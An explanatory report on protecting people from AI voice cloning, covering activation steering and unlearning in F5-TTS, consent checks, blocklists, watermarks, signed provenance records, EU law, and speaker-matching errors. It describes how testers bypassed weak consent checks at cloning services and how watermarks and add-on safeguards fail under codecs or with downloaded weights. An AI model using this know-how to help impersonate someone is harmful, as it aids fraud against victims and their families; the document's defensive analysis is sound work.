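*Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) presents TruS, a method that avoids retraining. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and changes the numbers that pass through the model while it generates speech. Lee, Shin and Lee built TruS on F5-TTS, the freely available model trained on Emilia. F5-TTS turns noise into speech over a series of steps.

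1. In advance, the operator runs recordings of 30 other speakers through the model and averages its internal activations, the numbers that each layer produces at each step. The average stands for a voice in general.
2. When someone submits a sample of a person who has opted out, the software subtracts this average from the activations for that sample and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction, S, that represents what is distinctive about the person.
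3. It selects the layers and steps where the person's activations differ most from the average.
4. There, it removes the part of the activations, X, that lies along S:

new X = X − 1.2 × (X · S) × S

If X is (3, 4) and S is (1, 0), then X · S is 3 and the new X is (3 − 3.6, 4) = (−0.6, 4). The distinctive part has gone from 3 to −0.6, and the rest, which should carry the words and the emotion, is still 4.

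| Speakers (ten in each group) | Similarity before | Similarity with TruS | Wrong words before | Wrong words with TruS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the training corpus | 0.657 | 0.477 | 3.36% | 3.25% |
| Not in the corpus | 0.668 | 0.488 | 2.03% | 3.26% |

TruS works about equally well on people like Halima and people like Dennis, and it needs only one short recording of each. Clones of everyone else stay unchanged because the software doesn't steer them. In a separate test with emotional speech, the emotion also stayed almost unchanged.

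A similarity of 0.477 leaves much of the likeness in place. People who know Dennis might still recognise him, and "erasing" a voice overstates the result. A cruder unlearning method lowered the similarity to 0.106 in the same experiment, but it also ruined the clones of other speakers.

Lee and colleagues also reran Teacher-Guided Unlearning on F5-TTS, using its makers' code. The run took 430 hours on two graphics processors and lowered similarity only to 0.510, well above the 0.169 that the method's makers report on Voicebox. The two tests used different models and corpora, and researchers seldom tune a rival method as carefully as their own, so it isn't clear which result would hold for a commercial model. Lee and colleagues also write that the earlier methods can't handle people outside the training set, but they overlook the one such speaker that Kim and colleagues tested.

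To decide when to act, TruS compares each submitted sample with embeddings the operator keeps of everyone who has opted out. This comparison relies on a similarity threshold, so it is prone to the same errors as any other. The software may miss Halima on a bad phone line or distort the voice of a customer who sounds like her. The operator also has to store biometric data about the people who opted out, who are the least likely to want it stored.

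### Once the weights are public

Both methods assume that the company controls the only copy of the model. If the weights are public, steering can't prevent impersonation, because TruS is extra software around the model and anyone who runs their own copy can leave it out.

Teacher-Guided Unlearning changes the model's weights, so a company that unlearns a voice before its first release gives every user the altered model. This protects against casual misuse, but someone with the weights could presumably train the model on the person's voice again. The published tests don't show how much speech that would take. A company that has already released the original can only publish a replacement and ask people to switch, much as LAION asked owners of the old dataset to delete entries.

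F5-TTS is already public, so a fraudster who has a copy can keep cloning Dennis's voice from his birthday speech, whatever its makers change in later versions.

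## Control who can be cloned, and trace a clone

Many people who want a cloned voice pay a company to make it rather than run a model at home. The company can check whether the speaker agreed, and it can mark the audio, which may help someone recognise the clone later. Unlike removal from a corpus, both controls can protect Dennis as well as Halima.

### Ask for the speaker's consent

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* summarises a March 2025 test of Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. It concludes that four failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The testers easily cloned voices with those four from publicly available audio, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025).

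According to NBC Miami, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo (the company that Lehrman and Sage sued) only had the user tick a box saying the speaker had given permission. Resemble AI required a live recording instead of an uploaded file, but the testers easily got past this because a live recording doesn't establish who is speaking. Descript made the user record a specific consent statement, the only safeguard that worked reasonably well.

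A company may also apply its checks only to a more expensive version. In Proof News' earlier article *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent*, an ElevenLabs spokesperson pointed to a voice check in the professional version, which cost $99 a month. The reporters had used the $5 version. Checking only the expensive version does little to protect fraud victims, since a fraudster can buy the cheap one.

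The most recent test covers only Speechify. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, working with law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, sent regulators a complaint about the company. By then Speechify was asking users to read a script aloud, a step that the 2025 test doesn't mention. But the federation's *Draft Complaint* (2026) alleges that the software never compared the user's words with the script, and that users could skip the reading. The testers cloned a private person and a public figure, and the clones read typical scam messages. These are an advocacy group's allegations, and no regulator appears to have ruled on them.

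A reading is useful only if software checks both the words and the voice. *Alania-2*, the Turkish system, does this for its "professional" clones, which it makes by fine-tuning on one to five minutes of speech:

1. The speaker receives a random sentence in the browser, one of about three million. It expires after 15 minutes.
2. The speaker reads it aloud, and speech recognition software checks the words.
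3. An encoder compares the voice with the uploaded recordings. A similarity of 0.45 or more counts as a match.

The random sentence and the time limit make it hard to prepare a recording in advance. The company also blocks its own service from generating any sentence that a speaker is still due to read, but it can't control what other services generate.

The developers tested the voice match on 13 consenting speakers. It wrongly accepted 0.45 percent of 2,460 pairs of recordings from different people, or about 11 pairs. They also report that it rejects 0.5 percent of genuine readings, but this must be an estimate, because they had only 84 genuine pairs and a single rejection would be 1.2 percent. Even if the test had rejected none of the 84 pairs, the true rate could still be about 3.5 percent (0.965⁸⁴ ≈ 0.05).

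Alania-2's "instant" clones need only 3 to 30 seconds of audio and have no live check. *Alania-2* acknowledges that the user's statement of consent is the only safeguard against misuse. Instant clones are less accurate than professional ones, with an average similarity to the speaker of about 0.65 compared with 0.77. But Dennis's birthday speech would be long enough to make one, and a fraudster would falsely state that he had agreed. The developers plan to add live checks to this mode.

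Live checks also exclude some people with a good reason to clone a voice. A person who can't speak because of motor neurone disease can't read a random sentence aloud, even if the old recordings are of their own voice. A service that requires a live reading needs another way to verify them, such as having staff check identity documents.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
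| Ticked box | The user made a promise | Whether the promise is true |
| Live recording | The sound came through a microphone | Who is speaking |
| Consent statement read aloud | Somebody said the words | Whether that person is the one in the sample, unless software compares the voices |
| Random sentence with a voice match | The speaker probably took part | Whether someone pressured or misled the speaker |

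### Keep a list of protected voices

A service can also block the cloning of certain people by storing their embeddings and comparing each new sample with those. Such a blocklist suits politicians and celebrities, since anyone can find recordings of them. ElevenLabs started one in early 2024, beginning with candidates in US and British elections. A few months later, Michigan Public's *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* (2024) reported that some of the most popular tools still let users impersonate political leaders.

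Gaps remain two years later. The Consumer Federation of America reports that its testers used Speechify to clone Joe Biden's voice from a speech, then had the clone repeat the message of a fake Biden call that New Hampshire voters received in 2024. Alania-2 has no policy on public figures beyond its consent rule.

A longer blocklist turns away more innocent customers. Suppose a service uses voice-matching software that wrongly accepts 0.45 percent of strangers as a match, as Alania-2's does. That rate is tolerable when the software compares a customer with one protected voice. With 100 protected voices and independent errors, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.9955¹⁰⁰, or about 36 percent. With thousands of voices, the service would refuse almost everybody.

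A stricter threshold reduces these mistakes but misses more of the protected people. The service could also respond to a match with a live check instead of a refusal, so that customers who merely sound like a politician can show that the voice is theirs. This could make a longer list workable, but the service would still have to store biometric data about everyone on it.

People who aren't on any list can only ask for removal after a clone appears. OECD's *French Voice Actors Win Removal of AI-Cloned Voice Models* (2026) reports that 25 actors had 47 models of their voices taken down from the platforms Fish Audio and VoiceDub. Users can no longer pick those voices from a menu, but anyone with a short clip of one of the actors can still make a new clone.

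### Hide a mark in the output

A watermark is a hidden signal that software can find later. AudioSeal, which Meta released in 2024, is one of the best-known systems for speech. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) explains that a neural network generates a signal and adds it to the finished sound wave. The whole process has four steps:

1. The generator network receives the speech and produces a very quiet signal that fits it.
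2. The software adds the two together, so marked speech = speech + signal.
3. Later, a detector network examines a recording and estimates, for each moment, how likely it is that the signal is present.
4. The software combines these estimates into one score. If the score passes a threshold, it reports a mark.

Meta trained the generator and the detector together. The generator learned to keep the signal hard to hear, while the detector learned to find it after common changes such as compression and added noise. The signal can also carry a short code that identifies, for example, which version of a model produced the speech.

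*Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) compares AudioSeal with the older WavMark and with its own method, DeltaMark. The table gives the share of marked clips that each detector found after processing.

| Processing | AudioSeal | DeltaMark | WavMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 at a low bit rate | 100% | 100% | 96.7% |
| AAC, another common format | 100% | 100% | 100% |
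| A neural codec, best quality tested | 91.0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| The same codec, lowest quality tested | 55.2% | 96.5% | 0% |
| A different neural codec | 0% | 6.9% | 0% |

AudioSeal raised no false alarms in these tests, and DeltaMark wrongly flagged at most 1 percent of unmarked clips. AudioSeal's mark survives ordinary compression very well. Neural codecs are harder for a mark to survive because the sound they rebuild may leave out a signal too quiet to matter to a listener.

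Other tests had similar results. *NeuMark* (2026) found that AudioSeal and WavMark held up well under conventional signal processing but degraded severely under neural codecs, and that every method had difficulty with changes in playback speed. *CRAW* (2026) cites research by O'Reilly and colleagues in which marks added after generation failed almost completely under neural codecs and denoisers. All the 2026 papers present a rival method, so the researchers had a reason to choose tests that are difficult for AudioSeal. But the papers agree with each other, and they also report AudioSeal's good results under ordinary compression.

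These weaknesses matter even if nobody tries to remove the mark. *CRAW* points out that phone calls, video conferences and online platforms routinely pass speech through codecs, denoisers and other enhancement software. The mark may be gone by the time a clone of Dennis's voice reaches his sister, and her phone probably has no detector.

Detectors can also report marks that aren't there. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) ran unmarked synthetic speech through neural codecs eight times, then tested it for marks. In the worst combinations of speech model and codec, AudioSeal wrongly reported a mark in 10.5 to 75.3 percent of clips, while the rival methods stayed at or below 2.5 percent. The threshold used for AudioSeal also didn't carry over to human recordings. Most recordings go through fewer than eight passes, so these figures don't contradict the clean result above. But a checker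 who wants to use a detector as evidence should first run it on genuine human speech that has gone through the same processing as the disputed clip. Otherwise, someone could dismiss a real recording of Halima as a fake.

A mark is most useful for tracing a clip to the company that generated it. It doesn't show whom the clip imitates or whether that person agreed. If the company keeps records, it can look up the account and the reference sample, but the account may not identify the person who used it. According to the complaint, Speechify asked only for an email address to open an account.

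### Attach a signed record

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, whose founders include Adobe and Microsoft, publishes a standard for recording where an image, video or audio file came from. The record, which the standard calls a manifest, works like this:

1. The camera or software that makes the file writes down what it did, for example that an AI model generated the picture.
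2. It computes a hash of the content and adds it to the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret cryptographic key.
4. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public certificate. If someone has altered the manifest, the signature no longer fits. If someone has altered the picture or sound, the hash no longer fits.

A valid manifest is good evidence of which tool signed the file. If Ruth's wedding photographer used a camera that signs its pictures, the photographer could show that the original photo is genuine when an altered version appears. A manifest is not evidence of consent, because a cloning service could attach a valid one to a clone that Dennis never agreed to.

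Kato points out that a missing manifest proves nothing. Most genuine recordings have never had one, including the birthday video that Dennis's daughter posted. Converting a file to another format also routinely strips the manifest, because it is stored beside the sound or picture, not within it. The standard allows a watermark or fingerprint to reconnect a file with its lost manifest, but Kato thinks this is not yet robust for audio.

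### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. People and companies that publish deepfakes must also disclose that the content is artificial, though the duty is lighter for art and satire, and purely personal use is exempt.

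These duties began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission had proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to meet the marking duty, but in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2026. Anyone checking an older system should confirm that date in the published law. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

The Act doesn't prescribe a technique, so its effect depends on what regulators accept as robust. The Alania-2 service, for example, labels each response as AI-generated in its headers, the technical information a server sends along with the audio. Its developers say they don't yet watermark the sound. A person who hears one of its clones over the phone never receives the label, so it is hard to see how such a label alone could count as robust.

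### Trace a clone to the person it imitates

If a clone has no mark or manifest, a checker may try to identify the imitated person by comparing the clip with a list of enrolled voices. Long lists cause problems here, as they do for blocklists.

Suppose an actors' union enrols 10,000 voices and uses software with a false match rate of 0.1 percent. Comparing a suspicious clip with every enrolled voice wrongly matches it to about ten people. If the real target is enrolled and the software finds them, the list has about eleven names, and a name picked at random from it is right about 9 percent of the time. If the target isn't enrolled, every name on the list is wrong.

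To keep the chance of any false match near 1 percent, the union would need a false match rate of about one in a million (0.01 ÷ 10,000). A threshold that strict would miss many real clones.

Kato's 2026 study of Japanese voice actors shows that voices are related, although the arithmetic treats them as unrelated. The study covers 1,168 actors from a professional directory with 1,839 entries. Kato collected their published voice samples, mostly from their agencies' websites, and cut the roughly 63 hours of audio into pieces of three to four seconds.

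#### Why the error doesn't go away

When the known and unknown recordings could come from the same file, an encoder trained on Japanese voice actors named the wrong actor for 1.4 percent of the pieces, compared with 2.6 percent for Kato's best combination of general encoders. When the recordings had to come from different files, the advantage disappeared: the error rate was 13.9 percent for the encoder trained on voice actors and 13 percent for Kato's combination.

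Adjusting the threshold can't fix a wrong ranking. Suppose a clip of actor A scores 0.71 against A and 0.73 against actor B. A threshold of 0.70 returns both, with B first, a threshold of 0.72 returns only B, and no threshold returns only A. With the stronger general-purpose encoders, the right actor and the closest wrong one scored less than 0.02 apart on 5 to 9 percent of these actors' pieces.

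Kato therefore also tried methods that can change the order of the candidates. These methods cut the error from 3.9 to 2.6 percent in one comparison, but more complex versions did not reduce it further. Kato concludes that the remaining error comes from how the encoders arrange these voices.

One reason is that an actor's different styles can sound like different people. Kato compared the actors with professional speakers reading in a neutral voice, and the error rate for the actors was about 23 times as high. When the comparison group also whispered, spoke in falsetto and read more varied sentences, the ratio fell to 2.6. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from the range of styles, though the actors also seem to sound more like each other than ordinary speakers do.

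#### Missed victims and wrong accusations

Clones add another difficulty because the embeddings of synthetic speech differ slightly from those of real speech. Kato cloned the voices of 120 actors with the Seed-VC system and compared two encoders at two thresholds.

| Encoder and threshold | Clones that matched their real target | Clones whose best match was an innocent actor |
|---|---|---|
| General English encoder, balanced threshold | 68.2% | 19.0% |
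| General English encoder, strict threshold | 14.2% | 0.3% |
| Actor-trained encoder, balanced threshold | 81.8% | 1.5% |
| Actor-trained encoder, strict threshold | 57.1% | 0.0% |

With the general encoder, the checker either accuses many people wrongly or misses most victims. The actor-trained encoder does better at both thresholds, but at the strict one it still misses more than two in five clones.

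The mistakes are also systematic. When several clones of one actor were matched to the wrong person, they tended to be matched to the same wrong person. The general encoder also misidentified recordings of women 24.5 percent of the time, compared with 6.3 percent for men. That gap disappeared with the actor-trained encoder.

Software can also flag a voice as a clone when no one was cloned. Kato generated 60 voices from written descriptions, with no reference sample, and 12 to 17 percent of them matched a real actor's voice, depending on which of two encoders was used. The speech generator's training data is secret, so some of these voices may partly derive from real actors. But the two encoders never flagged the same voice, which suggests the matches were coincidental.

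This matters for a company that licenses one actor's voice and then faces a claim from another who sounds similar. Its contract shows where the clone came from, but it doesn't disprove the resemblance. When Kato compared each clone with one named actor, a randomly chosen actor who was not the clone's source matched 3 to 10 percent of the time, while the one whom the clone most resembled matched 8 to 43 percent. An actor who hears a voice like their own and goes to court is more likely to be a close match than a random one.

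Kato recommends using such software to select clips for human review, not to trigger takedowns. The software should use an encoder suited to the voices, set a separate threshold for each speaker and be able to give no answer. In one test, the general encoder's error fell from 13.3 to 4.4 percent when the least certain half of the pieces were left unanswered. Kato didn't test the recommended system as a whole, and human reviewers can also be wrong, since listeners often mistake a clone for the real speaker.

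#### The encoder's own training data

The encoder that protected the actors best was reportedly trained on about 7 million clips that were taken from commercial visual novels (story-based video games) and distributed without the voice actors' consent. At least 21 percent of the actors in Kato's study appear by name in its training data. Kato used the encoder for research but doesn't recommend deploying it, and argues that studios could help build one from recordings whose speakers consented. No ready-made encoder of that kind is available.

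Kato acknowledges that the study has a similar problem, because it cloned actors without asking them. But Kato did not publish the clones or name the people the software wrongly flagged.

### When anyone can run the model

Like steering, most of these controls are steps that a company adds around a model, so someone who downloads the model can leave them out.

| Control | On a company's service | With a downloaded model |
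|---|---|---|
| Consent check | The company can require it for every clone | Nobody checks |
| Blocklist | The company can compare every sample | Nobody compares |
| Watermark | The company can mark all output | Present only if the user keeps that step |
| Signed record | The company can sign every file | Present only if the user wants one |
| Comparison with enrolled voices | Possible, but unreliable | Possible, and equally unreliable |

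Ahmed and colleagues write that the software for BanglaBox, their Bangla voice-cloning model, applies a watermark "unconditionally to every generated waveform", using a tool that came with the English model they started from. But they have also published the weights and code, so users can change the software to leave the watermark out. Their consent procedure covers the studio speakers who supplied training data, but nothing checks whether the person in a reference sample agreed to be cloned.

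The release also goes beyond those speakers' consent. They agreed only to non-commercial research use, but the corpus's Creative Commons licence and the model's licence both permit commercial use.

Other developers leave the safeguards to later users. In *ParsVoice*, Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Faili and Shakery (2025) describe 2,200 hours of Persian audiobook speech, which they used to adapt an open cloning model. They encourage later users to obtain speakers' consent and to watermark what they publish. They limit access to the audio to non-commercial research, but about 40 percent of the audiobooks don't name a narrator, so someone who wanted to use one of those voices might not know whom to ask for consent.

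A developer could instead train a model so that its own output carries the mark, leaving no separate marking step to skip. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, voice models learned a hidden code from marked clips, which suggests that this is possible. Further training might weaken such a mark, so it would catch careless users more reliably than determined ones. The EU's marking duty has no general exemption for open-source systems, but a fraudster who runs one at home is unlikely to comply.

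### Platforms, telephone companies and banks

If the cloning software has no checks, the first company that can intervene is often one that carries the clone or moves the money.

Platforms can keep manifests and watermarks when they process uploads, and show users the information in them. A missing mark shouldn't count as proof that a recording is genuine. Platforms can also act quickly on complaints from people who have been imitated. Those that let users share ready-made voices can ask for proof of consent before publishing one, which would have spared the 25 French actors from having to find the models themselves.

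Telephone companies are in a weaker position because they can't reliably hear whether a voice is synthetic, and analysing every conversation would be a serious intrusion. They can check the number, however. US rules require carriers to sign caller ID information on internet-based parts of the network, which helps show whether the caller has a right to use the number on the screen but doesn't verify the voice. In February 2024, after the fake Biden call, the US Federal Communications Commission confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the law on robocalls, so callers generally need prior consent to use them. The commission later fined the political consultant behind the call $6 million, and the company that carried it paid $1 million in a settlement.

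Banks can do the most, because a fraudulent call usually has to end in a payment. They should not treat a voice as a password. In Kato's tests, most Seed-VC clones matched the person they imitated at the encoders' balanced threshold, so a voice match alone could let Halima's impersonator into her account. A bank can instead ask her to confirm the request in its app, or hang up and call the number it already has for her.

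Identity checks wouldn't protect Dennis's sister, because she would make the transfer herself. Her bank can delay an unusual payment to a new account and ask what it is for. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims who were tricked into making a bank transfer within the UK, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, so both have a reason to stop the payment. US federal rules mainly cover transfers that the customer didn't authorise, so if she lived there, she might get nothing back.
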